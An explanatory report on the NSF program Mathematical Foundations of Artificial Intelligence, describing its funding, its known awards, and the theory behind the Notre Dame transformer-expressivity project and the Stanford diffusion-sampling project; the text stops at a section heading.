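# Projects and research teams funded by the NSF program on Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence

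## What the program pays for and who has been funded

Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (MFAI) is a grant program of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities. NSF opened it in May 2024 to pay academic teams to work out mathematically what AI systems can do, where they fail and what anyone can guarantee about them. A guarantee here is a proof that a system behaves in a stated way whenever stated assumptions hold. A good test score is weaker evidence because it covers only the inputs tested.

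Developers of a modern AI system choose a network design and a training method rather than writing the rules the system follows. Training then sets the network's parameters, its internal numbers, from data. Often the system works well but its developers cannot explain why. NSF's call for proposals, *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2024, NSF 24-569), lists some of these puzzles. One is double descent, in which a network's errors on new data can fall, then rise, then fall again as the network grows, whereas classical statistics predicts that they would keep rising. Another is why networks still work after pruning, the removal of many of their parameters. A third is in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt without further training.

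### What NSF asked for

The call sets four research goals:

- a mathematical understanding of what determines the capabilities and limits of current and coming AI systems;
- principles for designing and analyzing AI that have a mathematical basis;
- rigorous ways to characterize and validate learning algorithms and their predictions, along with research toward "provably reliable, translational, general-purpose AI systems and algorithms";
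- new collaborations across disciplines and between institutions.

"Provably reliable" is the most ambitious term, and it is hard to reconcile with "general-purpose". To prove that a system is reliable, someone must first define correct behavior for every input the proof covers. This is easy for a controller that must keep a temperature below a limit, but nobody has a complete specification for a system that answers any question in any language. NSF asks only for research "enabling" such systems, which allows for partial results about simplified models, the kind of work a three-year grant can realistically fund.

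NSF's slides for a June 2024 webinar, also titled *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), put the third goal a little more broadly, adding "quantifying uncertainties", meaning methods that measure how far to trust a prediction. According to the slides, reviewers must judge whether the team has a convincing plan for working together and how clearly the proposal sets out its mathematical innovations, in addition to NSF's usual two criteria of intellectual merit and benefit to society. Neither addition covers how far a theorem would carry over to a system in use, although NSF does want proposals to address relevance to applications, as stated in its call.

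Four of NSF's directorates, its largest internal units, sponsor the program: Mathematical and Physical Sciences; Computer and Information Science and Engineering; Engineering; and Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences. Teams are supposed to combine these disciplines as each project requires. Every proposal needs a collaboration plan of up to two pages, even when all the investigators work on one campus. It must also target one or more key technical obstacles and explain what the team will do if its first approach fails.

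NSF requires each principal investigator (PI, the researcher who leads a grant at an institution), co-PI and other senior member to hold a tenured or tenure-track post, or a full-time paid research or teaching post as their main job, at a US campus of a university or non-profit research organization. A professor who consults for an AI company can still take part, but people whose main job is at a company cannot. This excludes the full-time staff of the companies that train the largest models, who know the most about how those models were trained.

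MFAI follows several NSF programs on the theory of machine learning: TRIPODS, on the foundations of data science; Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning (MoDL), run with the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science; and the related SCALE MoDL. MoDL was a narrower program, for which NSF expected to make two awards.

### The money and the deadlines

NSF planned to make up to 15 awards in each competition. Each award would total between $500,000 and $1.5 million over 36 months. NSF expected to commit up to $8.5 million a year to new awards. Proposals were due on October 10, 2024; October 10, 2025; and October 9, 2026.

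Fifteen awards out of $8.5 million would average about $567,000, close to the bottom of the range. That is about $189,000 a year for a whole team, before universities deduct their overhead. The same budget would cover five awards of the maximum size, with $1 million left over. The webinar slides gave a looser estimate of 8 to 15 awards a year, and eight awards would average about $1.06 million. NSF could fund many small teams or a few large ones, but either way the awards are far smaller than what a company spends on training a leading model. They pay for researchers' time and perhaps some modest experiments.

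The last of the program's three deadlines has passed. *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (MFAI)* (2024), the program's entry on the federal grants website grants.gov, shows that the call closed on October 9, 2026 and was archived 30 days later, on November 8. The archiving looks routine, so it is poor evidence that NSF has cancelled anything, but NSF would have to issue new dates or a new call before it could take more proposals.

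Two other documents offer limited evidence about the program's future. NSF's *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs (MPS MathSci)*, a combined call for mathematics proposals, lists contacts for teams from algebra to topology but none for MFAI. That may mean little, because MFAI was never solely a mathematics program. Granted AI, a grant-search company, reports that the federal budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would eliminate the Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences directorate, one of MFAI's four sponsors. A vendor's page is a weak source for that, and the proposal may not be enacted. The directorate also seems to have a small role in the program, since it supplied only one of the twelve program officers named in MFAI's call.

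The existing competitions will fund projects for some years. The first grants started in August and September 2025, ten to eleven months after the first deadline. On the same timetable, projects from the October 2026 competition would start in late summer 2027 and run until 2030.

### How to read an award record

NSF publishes a record of every grant, including its abstract. The records list two grants titled *Mathematical Frontiers of Generative AI*, both running from September 1, 2025 to August 31, 2028. The University of Washington received $600,000 (award 2502281), with Zaid Harchaoui as principal investigator, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison received $200,000 (award 2502282), with Jelena Diakonikolas in the same role.

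These two grants fund one $800,000 project. In what NSF calls a collaborative award, each institution receives a separately numbered grant whose title begins with "Collaborative Research." Counting grants therefore overstates the number of projects. The Wisconsin grant, at $200,000, can be below the $500,000 minimum because that minimum applies to the whole project.

Both records describe a "standard grant", and in both the estimated total equals the funds obligated, so NSF has already committed the full sum. In a continuing grant, the other type that the call allows, NSF commits the money in installments. The two abstracts are nearly identical, except that the project "looks to advance" the capabilities of AI models in the Washington version and "will advance" them in the Wisconsin version. The difference probably reflects only editing. The full abstract of 2502282, which the commercial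 site FindGrants reproduces, ends with a list of the NSF divisions that share the cost. They come from the mathematics, engineering and computing directorates, with none from the social science directorate.

An award's title is a better guide to whether the program funded it than the program fields on its record, because NSF tells applicants in the call to begin the title with "MFAI:", or with "Collaborative Research: MFAI:" for a split project. On the Washington record, the "primary program" is a general NSF research account, and the remaining labels are "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" and "Machine Learning Theory". An NSF grant to Michigan State University from outside the program, *Statistical Understanding of Adversarial Training in Neural Networks*, has exactly the same labels.

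MFAI is easy to confuse with projects and programs that have similar names. *Professor in electrical and computer engineering part of $1.5M collaborative effort* (McAdory, 2025) describes an Auburn University project to strengthen the mathematical foundations of AI. The project is a research training grant without the "MFAI:" prefix, although its budget equals the MFAI maximum. NSF also has a program called AIMing, which it opened for proposals in 2024, 2025 and 2026. AIMing supports the use of computers and AI in mathematical reasoning, such as finding conjectures and checking proofs, while MFAI applies mathematics to AI.

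### The funded projects

The five MFAI projects that could be identified total about $3.9 million in funding. A dash in the table marks a detail that needs to be looked up in the NSF award record. The Stanford amount is rounded.

| Title or subject | Award numbers | Institutions and investigators | Amount | Dates | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Logic and the Theory of Neural Language Models* | 2502292 | Notre Dame: David Chiang | $760,000 | Aug 2025 – Jul 2028 | What language models can compute, described in formal logic |
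| *Mathematical Frontiers of Generative AI* | 2502281, 2502282 | University of Washington: Zaid Harchaoui; Wisconsin–Madison: Jelena Diakonikolas | $800,000 | Sep 2025 – Aug 2028 | When and why large generative models work |
| Stanford project on generative models | — | Stanford: — | about $0.9 million | — | Limits of generative models |
| Memorization project | 2502560, 2502561 | UCLA: Hayden Schaeffer; Purdue: Abolfazl Hashemi, Kaushik Roy | $1 million | — | Detecting and measuring what models memorize |
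| Feature-learning project | 2502259 | — | $475,000 | ends Sep 2028 | How training shapes a model's internal representation of data |

The Notre Dame details come from the award record, NSF's *Logic and the Theory of Neural Language Models*. UCLA Mathematics (2026) announced the memorization project, its three investigators and its split into two grants. FindGrants lists the feature-learning grant's abstract, amount and end date, but not its title, institution or investigator. That grant is $475,000, just under the program's minimum, so it is probably one part of a collaborative award, with a companion grant at another university that would raise the project's total.

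The table is almost certainly incomplete. The five projects account for about 46 percent of the $8.5 million that NSF expected to commit in a single year. They average about $780,000 each, so a full year's budget would pay for about eleven. If NSF spent all of it in the first competition, about six projects are missing from that round alone. NSF may have spent less, since under the call the number of awards depends on available funds and the quality of the proposals.

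The grants with known start dates all began in August or September 2025, which places them in the October 2024 competition. The six known grant numbers lie between 2502259 and 2502561, which is also consistent with proposals that reached NSF around the same deadline. The table has no project from the October 2025 competition, whose grants should have started in the late summer of 2026. Readers can look for other projects in the list of awards linked from NSF's program page, *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (MFAI)*. Without checking that list, one can't conclude that MFAI neglects a topic just because none of these five projects covers it.

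### Related work that NSF funds elsewhere

None of the five is mainly about robustness, optimization, graph learning or federated learning. NSF funds theory on all of these through grants outside MFAI, most of them smaller.

Of these, robustness is closest to the program's aim of provable reliability. The Michigan State grant, award 2515194, gives Yue Xing $180,000 from August 2025 to July 2028 to study adversarial training. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly to make a model fail, such as an image with a few changed pixels that a classifier mislabels. Adversarial training generates such inputs during training and teaches the model to get them right. This takes a lot of computation because the search for damaging changes must be repeated as the model changes, and good performance on the altered training examples may not carry over to new ones. The project's aims,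 as listed by NSF, include selective sampling to reduce the computation and methods for fine-tuning large pre-trained models so that they stay robust in later uses. A statistical theory of this kind can be used to estimate how much robustness to expect from a given amount of data under given assumptions, but it would not by itself certify that a particular model resists every attack.

NSF award 2513118, *Acceleration and Preconditioning Methods for Deep Learning*, provides $325,000 to Emory University for work on optimization led by Yuanzhe Xi. The full title begins with "Collaborative Research", so Emory's money is only part of the total. Training a network means adjusting its parameters in many small steps that reduce its error, and the steps are inefficient when the error is very sensitive to some combinations of parameters and barely sensitive to others. Preconditioning rescales the problem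 so that one step size suits all directions better. Acceleration methods such as Anderson mixing combine several earlier steps to estimate a better next one. Both techniques have long been used to solve systems of linear equations, and the project applies them to neural networks, where the mathematics is less well understood. Faster training mainly saves money, but a proof that a training method converges, and to what, is also needed for many guarantees about the finished model.

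NSF's $360,000 grant *Federated Optimization over Bandwidth-Limited Heterogeneous Networks* funds work on training models across many devices without moving their data to one place. This is hard because the devices hold different kinds of data and can send only a little information at a time. The grant's account code differs from the one on the MFAI grants and seems to refer to an earlier appropriation, so the award may well predate the program's first competition.

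The Massachusetts Institute of Technology holds NSF award 2509011, *Theoretical Foundations of Efficient and Scalable Graph Learning*, with Philippe Rigollet as PI. The project is on graph neural networks, which work on data made up of nodes and links, such as molecules or social networks. The researchers will design these networks to solve quadratic programs (a broad class of optimization problems), study which graphs certain designs can tell apart, and look for ways to stop networks with many layers from making all the nodes look alike.

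The three grants with known amounts range from $180,000 to $360,000, all below the MFAI minimum for a project. NSF already funded machine learning theory, so MFAI mainly adds larger grants and a requirement to work in mixed teams.

### Was the program's premise right?

NSF justified the program by warning in its call that gaps in the foundations of AI "will soon limit advances in machine learning", and that more computing power and experimentation alone look increasingly unlikely to close them. The Washington–Wisconsin team shares this outlook. In its abstract, the team writes of overcoming "the fundamental limits of brute-force scale", though it also acknowledges that current models surpass human experts on benchmarks through brute-force scale.

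The forecast about advances has so far been wrong. By December 2026, AI systems were far more capable than at the time of the call in May 2024, and they were still improving fast. MFAI was not responsible for this progress, since its first grants began only in August 2025. Most of the gain came from more computing and extensive experimentation, the methods NSF had doubted.

AI models have also contributed to research on the program's own subject. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), a theoretical paper on the design of AI models, credits GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with most of the work on one case of a theorem. The model established and proved the case starting from a hardness construction, a problem built to show that a task is difficult, which the human authors had supplied and which contained a non-trivial mathematical flaw. The authors also routinely used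 AI models to discuss proofs, write code and look for mistakes. The field seems unlikely to stall for lack of theory now that AI systems are helping to prove theorems about AI.

One defense of the forecast is that "soon" has no date attached, so the limit may yet arrive. But a forecast that no date can refute is a weak reason to spend money now. A better defense rests on the word "alone", because company research draws on decades of published theory, much of it from academics with public grants, and three of the people behind the layer-ordering paper had NSF support from outside MFAI. Nobody has tested whether AI would advance without any of this, so we cannot conclude from the record since 2024 that theory was unnecessary.

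The other half of the premise, that computing power and experiment will not close the gaps by themselves, holds up better because the gap NSF describes is one of explanation. If a model's accuracy on a test rises from 90 to 99 percent, its users still do not know which inputs produce the remaining errors, or whether the figure holds for inputs unlike those in the test. Further testing reduces uncertainty about similar inputs but reveals little about different ones. Greater scale may even make some problems worse. UCLA Mathematics lists memorization of training data, including private details, as a risk of larger models. Researchers in the field also still write about the explanation as something to come, as in the April 2026 paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

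MFAI is easier to justify as a way to gain understanding and guarantees than as a way to restart stalled progress. Even that justification has changed since 2024, because AI with enough computing power can now produce proofs. In the layer-ordering paper, people still supplied the construction and took responsibility for the result. Choosing the assumptions may be the step that AI does least to replace. A theorem about a simplified network is of little use if no real network meets its conditions, however quickly a machine can prove it. If proofs keep getting easier to produce, the MFAI teams will justify their funding mostly by finding assumptions that real systems satisfy.

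## What language models can and cannot compute: the Notre Dame project

The Notre Dame project tries to prove which tasks a language model can do on inputs of any length and which it can do only on short ones. It studies expressivity, the set of tasks that a type of model can carry out for some setting of its parameters, whether or not training finds that setting. The theorems are about simplified versions of the transformer, the network design behind most large language models.

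The computer scientist David Chiang leads the work under National Science Foundation award 2502292. His CV, on the University of Notre Dame website, lists two mathematical logicians, Anand Pillay and Peter Cholak, as partners on the grant. In 2023, the three wrote a paper on the limits of transformers.

Three newer papers acknowledge the award. Andy Yang, one of Chiang's doctoral students, is first author of all three, and neither Pillay nor Cholak co-wrote any of them. The earliest came out in June 2025, two months before the grant began, so the award could have paid for little of the work on it.

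### From a transformer to a formula

The team treats a transformer as a device that accepts or rejects strings. In this field, a "language" is a set of strings, such as all strings of balanced brackets. A transformer recognizes a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. The same parameters must work for strings of any length. Otherwise the question of which languages a transformer can recognize would be trivial, because a large enough network could store the right answer for every string up to a given length.

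Idealizing a transformer's attention, masking or precision differently can change which languages it recognizes. Attention is the step in which each position in the input draws on other positions. Real transformers use soft attention, which scores the other positions, turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted average. Under hard attention, the position with the highest score gets all the weight. Masking limits which positions each one can draw on, and in models that generate text, each position draws only on what came before it. Precision is the number of bits to which the network rounds its numbers.

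The last step is a proof in two directions. The researchers translate every formula of some logic into a transformer, which shows that transformers can do whatever the logic can define. They also show that transformers can do nothing more, by translating every transformer into a formula. If they manage only the translation into formulas, the logic is an upper limit on what transformers can do.

The team hopes to do more than match one type of network with one logic. In its abstract, reproduced by FindGrants, it describes its goal as a "Curry-Howard isomorphism for neural networks". The original Curry-Howard isomorphism pairs logical statements with data types, and proofs with programs. For example, a proof that A implies B corresponds to a program that turns any input of type A into an output of type B, and simplifying the proof corresponds to running the program. Because the match is one-to-one,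 researchers can translate results about proofs into results about programs, and vice versa.

Parts of such a dictionary for transformers already exist. Attention corresponds to operators that look back over the string or count things in it. The number of layers corresponds to how deeply a formula nests those operators, and information about position corresponds to extra symbols in the logic. According to the abstract, the team also plans work that connects finite model theory, the study of logic on finite objects such as strings, with continuous logic, in which truth comes in degrees. None of the three papers is about this connection, which is presumably the part of the plan that depends most on Pillay and Cholak.

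### Matching brackets by hand

A string of brackets balances if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The string (()) balances, but )(() does not, although it also has two of each.

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) expresses this test as a formula equivalent to a program in C-RASP, a small language that Yang and Chiang introduced in *Counting Like Transformers* (2024). A C-RASP program can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far meet some condition. A transformer with soft attention counts by giving every visible position the same weight.

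Two layers are enough for brackets. Let each opening bracket be worth +1 and each closing bracket −1. The first layer computes the average value so far and marks any position where it is negative. The second layer computes the share of positions that have a mark. The network accepts if, at the last position, both the average and the share are zero. Here is the computation for )(():

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
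|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Average so far (layer 1) | −1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Mark | yes | no | no | no |
| Share marked so far (layer 2) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The final average is 0 but the share is 1/4, so the network rejects the string. For (()) the averages are 1, 1, 1/3 and 0, so no position gets a mark and the network accepts. A one-layer program could not tell the two strings apart, because it can use only the total counts and the last symbol, which are the same for both.

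This method works at any length if the network does not round the sums inside attention. If it rounds everything, the equal weights become so small beyond some length that they round to zero.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) laid the groundwork for the project in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*. They showed that transformers with hard attention, masking that lets each position attend only to earlier ones, and no information about position numbers recognize exactly the star-free languages. These are the sets of strings that one can build from single symbols using concatenation, union and complement. Linear temporal logic, whose formulas express conditions such as "every symbol since the last x has been a y", defines the same sets.

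A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can recognize any star-free language, but it cannot recognize balanced brackets. Consider an automaton with m states and the m + 1 inputs made of 0 to m opening brackets. Two of these inputs, with p and q brackets, must leave the machine in the same state. If p closing brackets are added to each, only the string that began with p opening brackets balances, but the machine ends in the same state both times, so it accepts both strings or rejects both. It therefore gets some string of at most 2m symbols wrong, and so does any hard-attention transformer equivalent to it.

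The same kind of transformer succeeds when nesting is limited. For brackets nested at most two deep, Yang and colleagues compare each position with its neighbors to find adjacent pairs, then ignore those pairs. Among the brackets that remain, each opening one must be directly followed by a closing one, and each closing one directly preceded by an opening one. A similar construction works for any fixed depth. Such a network would pass every test on shallow brackets but still fail on deeper ones.

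Hard attention cannot compute parity, which is whether a string has an even number of 1s, at any fixed size. In an automaton for a star-free language, repeating the same input eventually stops changing the state, so for some k the automaton is in the same state after k ones as after k + 1. C-RASP cannot express parity either, because it cannot count modulo 2.

### Does depth matter as the theory predicts?

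Of the papers that acknowledge the award, *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* contains the most detailed result. Yang and colleagues studied transformers that use soft attention and masking, have no position encodings (signals that give the network each symbol's position), and round all their numbers except inside attention. They proved that such transformers with k layers can recognize exactly the languages that C-RASP can define with counts nested k deep. They also proved that each extra layer lets these transformers recognize more languages. For example, a network with k + 1 layers can recognize the strings made of exactly k + 1 alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a, but no network with k layers can. The string aabbba has three such blocks.

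Suppose, for contradiction, that a formula with counts nested k deep recognizes k + 1 blocks. Its innermost parts only compare the number of a's so far with the number of b's. On a graph with those two numbers as axes, each comparison is a straight boundary and each string traces a path. Any large enough region contains a smaller one that no boundary crosses. While a path is inside the smaller region, each innermost comparison has a fixed answer, and replacing the comparison with that answer removes a level of nesting. Repeating this leaves a formula with one level, which cannot distinguish b's followed by a's from a's followed by b's in the middle of the string, even though one order gives k + 1 blocks and the other k + 3.

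To test the theorem, the team trained transformers with one to ten layers to predict the set of symbols that could come next at each position. For this version of the task, the theory implies that k layers suffice for k + 2 blocks but not for k + 3. The training strings had 201 to 250 symbols, and the test strings had up to 400. The team counted an answer as correct only if the transformer was right at every position.

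| Blocks | Layers needed in theory | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with that many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 51% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| 7 | 5 | 49% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| 9 | 7 | 66% | 95% |
| 10 | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| 11 | 9 | 31% | 96% |
| 12 | 10 | 27% | 62% |

The results fit the theory well. Scores such as 77 percent are consistent with the theorem, which only rules out getting every string right. At 12 blocks, training failed to find a full solution, although one exists according to the theory. But the test favors the theory, because the team used the same languages it had chosen to separate the depths in its proof. The networks also had no position encodings. The team proved a similar theorem, with a different language, for several common encodings, but expects the predicted failures to appear only on extremely long inputs.

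One of the questions Barcelo and Chiang put to a July 2025 seminar on the theory of language models was whether predictions like these hold more widely. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) still calls this a central challenge. In the broadest attempt at an answer, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) derived predictions from seven theories for 19 tasks and compared them with trained models.

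C-RASP predicted more outcomes correctly than any other theory. When small transformers were trained and tested on strings of the same length, it was right on 16 of 19 tasks, compared with 15 for the star-free theory. When the test strings were up to eight times longer than the training strings, it was right on 13 of 16, compared with 10 for the star-free theory. For five pretrained language models answering without intermediate reasoning, C-RASP was right on 12 of 17 tasks, but predicting failure on every task would have been right on 15.

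Some predictions were also correct for the wrong reason. On parity, the small transformers scored between 49.7 and 59.1 percent on their own training examples, even when the strings had only eight symbols. Only 256 such strings exist, so a limit that applies to strings of unbounded length can hardly be the cause. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure to the training process. Chiang and Cholak had already built by hand a soft-attention transformer that computes parity.

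C-RASP also cannot do some things that transformers can. Because it weights all positions equally, it cannot find an earlier copy of the current symbol and identify the symbol that followed it. Small transformers learned this task, and 5 of the 27 designs that Altabaa and colleagues tried still performed it on longer strings. They also proved that, for one family of lookup tasks, a C-RASP program must be exponentially larger than the single soft-attention unit that performs the same task. The team's equivalence theorem matches a transformer's layers with nesting in a C-RASP program but does not keep the two similar in size.

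### How long must a test be?

Developers can only test a model on inputs up to some length, so they would like to know what length is enough. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) studied the most favorable case, where a learner knows the size of an unknown C-RASP program and sees its output on every string up to length N. They proved that no algorithm can calculate from that size an N large enough to determine the program's output on all longer strings, even when the counts are nested only two deep. The same holds for the corresponding two-layer transformers.

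The proof uses the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, which is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The team showed how to turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its symbols solve the equation. If an algorithm could calculate N, it could run the program on every string up to length N and so decide whether the equation has a solution. A sufficient N exists for each program size, since there are only finitely many programs of that size, but no algorithm can find it in general.

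Real hardware also rounds inside attention. For transformers that round everywhere, N is computable but in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the network. For example, a one-layer transformer with 16 bits of precision can accept exactly the strings that contain at least 65,536 a's. On any string shorter than 65,536 symbols, it behaves just like a network that rejects everything.

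Such transformers can count only up to a threshold. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of logic matters. Translating through a simple temporal logic produces a transformer with 1,000 layers to recognize a string of a thousand a's, while translating through a restricted form of C-RASP produces one with a single layer. One layer was also enough in experiments.

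The project's abstract says that distinguishing tasks a model can solve at every scale from those on which it is "guaranteed to fail" at larger scales can be crucial, "particularly where safety guarantees are needed". Tests on short inputs will not reveal the difference. Someone with a proof of failure can limit the length of the input or use an ordinary program instead, though the proof seldom shows at what length a particular trained model will start to fail. A proof that some transformer could succeed is less useful, because the one that training produces may still fail.

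### What changes when models write out their steps

The obvious objection is that, in practice, language models generate text instead of accepting or rejecting strings. They also often write out intermediate steps before answering, and many can run code.

The project's paper *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) examines which results about transformers that accept or reject their input also hold for transformers that generate text one symbol at a time. Many do, including the result that transformers with hard attention cannot compute parity. But with soft attention and rounding throughout, a transformer that generates text can express more than one that only accepts or rejects, so a proof that the latter cannot do something may not apply to a chatbot.

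Intermediate steps make a much bigger difference. To compute parity, a model can go through the string and write "even" or "odd" after each symbol, so that each step depends only on the previous word and the next symbol. Earlier theorems, which Yang, Chiang and Angluin summarize, show that transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of intermediate steps may grow as a polynomial in the length of the input. Reasoning also helped in tests by Altabaa and colleagues. Without it, the pretrained models reliably solved only two simple tasks, both of which require only finding a single item in a list. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size tested. The exceptions included binary addition and brackets, though the required answer format probably explains the failures on brackets.

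The single-pass theorems therefore don't rule out language models computing parity or matching deeply nested brackets. With intermediate steps, the question becomes how many steps a task requires, and researchers have begun to prove minimums for particular problems. A model that can run code can avoid most of the steps by writing a short program. The original limits still apply when a model must answer immediately, such as when a developer uses it as a fast filter that labels each text in a single pass.

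## Limits of generative models: the Stanford and Washington–Wisconsin projects

A generative model turns random numbers into a new image, sentence or other object that resembles its training data. Mathematically, it draws samples from a probability distribution. The Stanford project studies which distributions such models can sample, and how fast. The National Science Foundation gave Stanford University $900,000 for *Computational and Statistical Limits in Generative Sampling* (award 2501597), which runs from September 2025 to August 2028. Nima Anari is the principal investigator, and the record lists no co-PIs.

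The project focuses on diffusion models, which many image generators use. According to its abstract, some distributions are easy to sample, but a broad class of efficient diffusion models cannot sample them.

### How a diffusion model works

To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to data. Let x be a training example, written as a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and let g be Gaussian noise, d independent draws from a bell curve. The noisy version is

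y(t) = t·x + √t·g

Here t is the signal-to-noise ratio. At t = 0, y(t) contains nothing of the example x, and as t grows, y(t)/t approaches x. A neural network, the denoiser, learns to estimate x from y(t) by minimizing the average squared error. The ideal denoiser m(y, t) returns the average of all the examples that could have produced y, weighted by their probability given y.

Generation goes from noise to data. The sampler starts at y = 0 and takes many small steps of length Δ, with fresh Gaussian noise z each time:

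y(t + Δ) = y(t) + Δ·m(y(t), t) + √Δ·z

With the ideal denoiser and very small steps, y(t)/t ends up as a sample from the target distribution. This formulation comes from *Sampling, Diffusions, and Stochastic Localization* (Montanari, 2023). Developers more often describe the process as gradually adding noise to the data and then running that in reverse, which is equivalent after rescaling y and changing the time variable.

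Suppose the target is a single number that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The ideal denoiser is then tanh(y), an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. At y = 0 it returns 0, because both values are equally likely. Noise soon pushes y to one side, say to 0.5. There the denoiser returns 0.46, and the next steps tend upward. By y = 2 it returns 0.96. No single step determines the outcome, and the sampler ends at +1 in half the runs and at −1 in the other half.

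Stochastic localization describes the same process by tracking the distribution of x given y(t). At the start, this distribution is the whole target. As t grows, it narrows to a single point, which is the sample. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian, since other ways of revealing x gradually also produce generators, such as revealing its d numbers one at a time in random order. *Parallel Sampling via Autospeculation* (Anari, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the counterpart of diffusion for models that fill in missing words in any order. *Low-Dimensional Adaptation of Rectified Flow* (2026) derives flow-based image generators from the stochastic localization process by rescaling.

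### Easy to sample, hard for diffusion

The abstract's claim matches a result that Montanari and Vu (2025) proved in *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions*. Both work at Stanford, but they credit their funding to a different NSF award (DMS-2031883), the Simons Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. Their paper first appeared in March 2025, six months before the grant began, so it looks more like a starting point for the project than a product of it.

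Their main example is a random n × n matrix x, built from a list u of n numbers. In u, k randomly chosen entries are each +1/√k or −1/√k, and the rest are zero. The entry of x in row i and column j is u_i times u_j. A few lines of code can produce such a matrix.

Removing noise from one is much harder, because the noise hides which k positions matter. With unlimited computing time, one can recover x almost perfectly once t exceeds about 2k·log(n/k). But if k is much larger than √n and much smaller than n, researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n) does better than a blank guess until t reaches about n/2. For n = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000, these thresholds are roughly 92,000 and 500,000. Between them is a conjectured information-computation gap, where the data contain enough information to recover x but no efficient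 algorithm can do it. There is a lot of evidence for this conjecture, and researchers have to assume something like it to prove results in this area, much as complexity theorists assume that P and NP differ.

The gap causes generation to fail. Below n/2, an efficient denoiser keeps its error low by returning almost zero, which is roughly the average of all the possible matrices, so the sampler's steps consist almost entirely of noise. When t passes n/2, the denoiser could recover a matrix if y contained one, but y is still nearly pure noise, and a good denoiser also returns about zero on pure noise. The sampler therefore finishes with a blank matrix. Inside the gap, the ideal denoiser would have started to steer the sampler toward a particular matrix, but no efficient program can compute the ideal denoiser's output there.

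Montanari and Vu proved two versions of this. One starts with any efficient denoiser that returns almost nothing below the threshold, and assumes that an efficient test can distinguish signal from noise above it. They modify the denoiser so that below the threshold it returns zero whenever its output would be suspiciously large, and above the threshold it returns zero whenever the test finds no signal. This rarely changes the output on genuine noisy data. In the matrix example, the squared difference between the original and modified denoisers, summed over all noise levels, shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. During generation, however, the modified denoiser keeps the sampler near zero, and its samples are about as far from the target as a matrix of zeros is.

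That leaves open whether training could produce a better denoiser with an equally low error. The other theorem rules out most candidates. It shows that every efficient, nearly optimal denoiser samples incorrectly if it returns nearly zero on pure noise and is sufficiently smooth above the threshold, meaning that a small change in y changes the output only a little. The idea is that the sampler has accumulated only a small drift by the threshold, so y is still close to pure noise. Smoothness then keeps the output close to zero, so the drift stays small in the following steps too.

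The smoothness condition and the requirement of good denoising both limit the result. Montanari and Vu construct an efficient "denoiser" that samples perfectly by drawing one random matrix at the start and returning it whatever the input. Its denoising error is twice that of a blank guess, so training for low error would never produce it. The failure is therefore specific to the standard method of learning to denoise and then following the denoiser.

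They also tested the recipe with n = 350 and k = 20, training a graph neural network on a target that was a blank matrix half the time and a random matrix of the kind above the other half. The network removed noise better than two standard algorithms, but none of the three got past the barrier at t = n/2. Nearly all the matrices the network generated were close to blank. The distance between the generated and target distributions was at least 0.48, close to the theoretical prediction of 0.50 for large n, but the researchers had picked this problem because the theory applies to it.

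Physicists had encountered similar problems before. EPFL's *Navigating the labyrinth* describes a study in which Florent Krzakala, Lenka Zdeborová and their team compared neural generators with traditional samplers on problems related to spin glasses, which are models of disordered magnets. Montanari and Vu list this work among several earlier cases where diffusion appeared to fail and an older method would probably succeed. None of those papers stated a formal theorem.

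### What an impossibility result means for a real generator

Developers of a diffusion model watch its denoising error during training. Montanari and Vu's result shows that an error close to the best any efficient program can achieve does not prove that the samples are right, so developers have to examine the samples themselves. Unlimited training data or smaller steps would not help, because the obstacle is the amount of computation the denoiser requires.

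The theorems concern artificial distributions in the limit of very large matrices. They do not identify any image generator that fails, and Montanari and Vu make no claim about photographs. Natural images may well avoid the hard cases. The outline of a face is visible through heavy noise and the details emerge gradually as the noise decreases, so an efficient denoiser probably has useful information at every stage. The quality of current generators also suggests this, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because every image a generator produces can look realistic even if it never produces some kinds of image.

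A different representation can also remove the obstacle. In the matrix example, a diffusion model can sample the list u without difficulty, and a multiplication then gives x. Many image generators already run diffusion on a compressed version of the image instead of on its pixels. But Montanari and Vu point out that finding the right representation from data can itself be hard.

Most text generators write one word after another and add no Gaussian noise, so these theorems do not cover them, but they can face a similar difficulty. For example, a text that gives the product of two large random primes, followed by the primes, is easy to write by choosing the primes first. A model that must write the product first, without intermediate steps, then has to factor it, which cryptographers assume is infeasible on ordinary computers. A model that can write intermediate steps can avoid this by choosing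 the primes at the start.

### How many steps does generation need?

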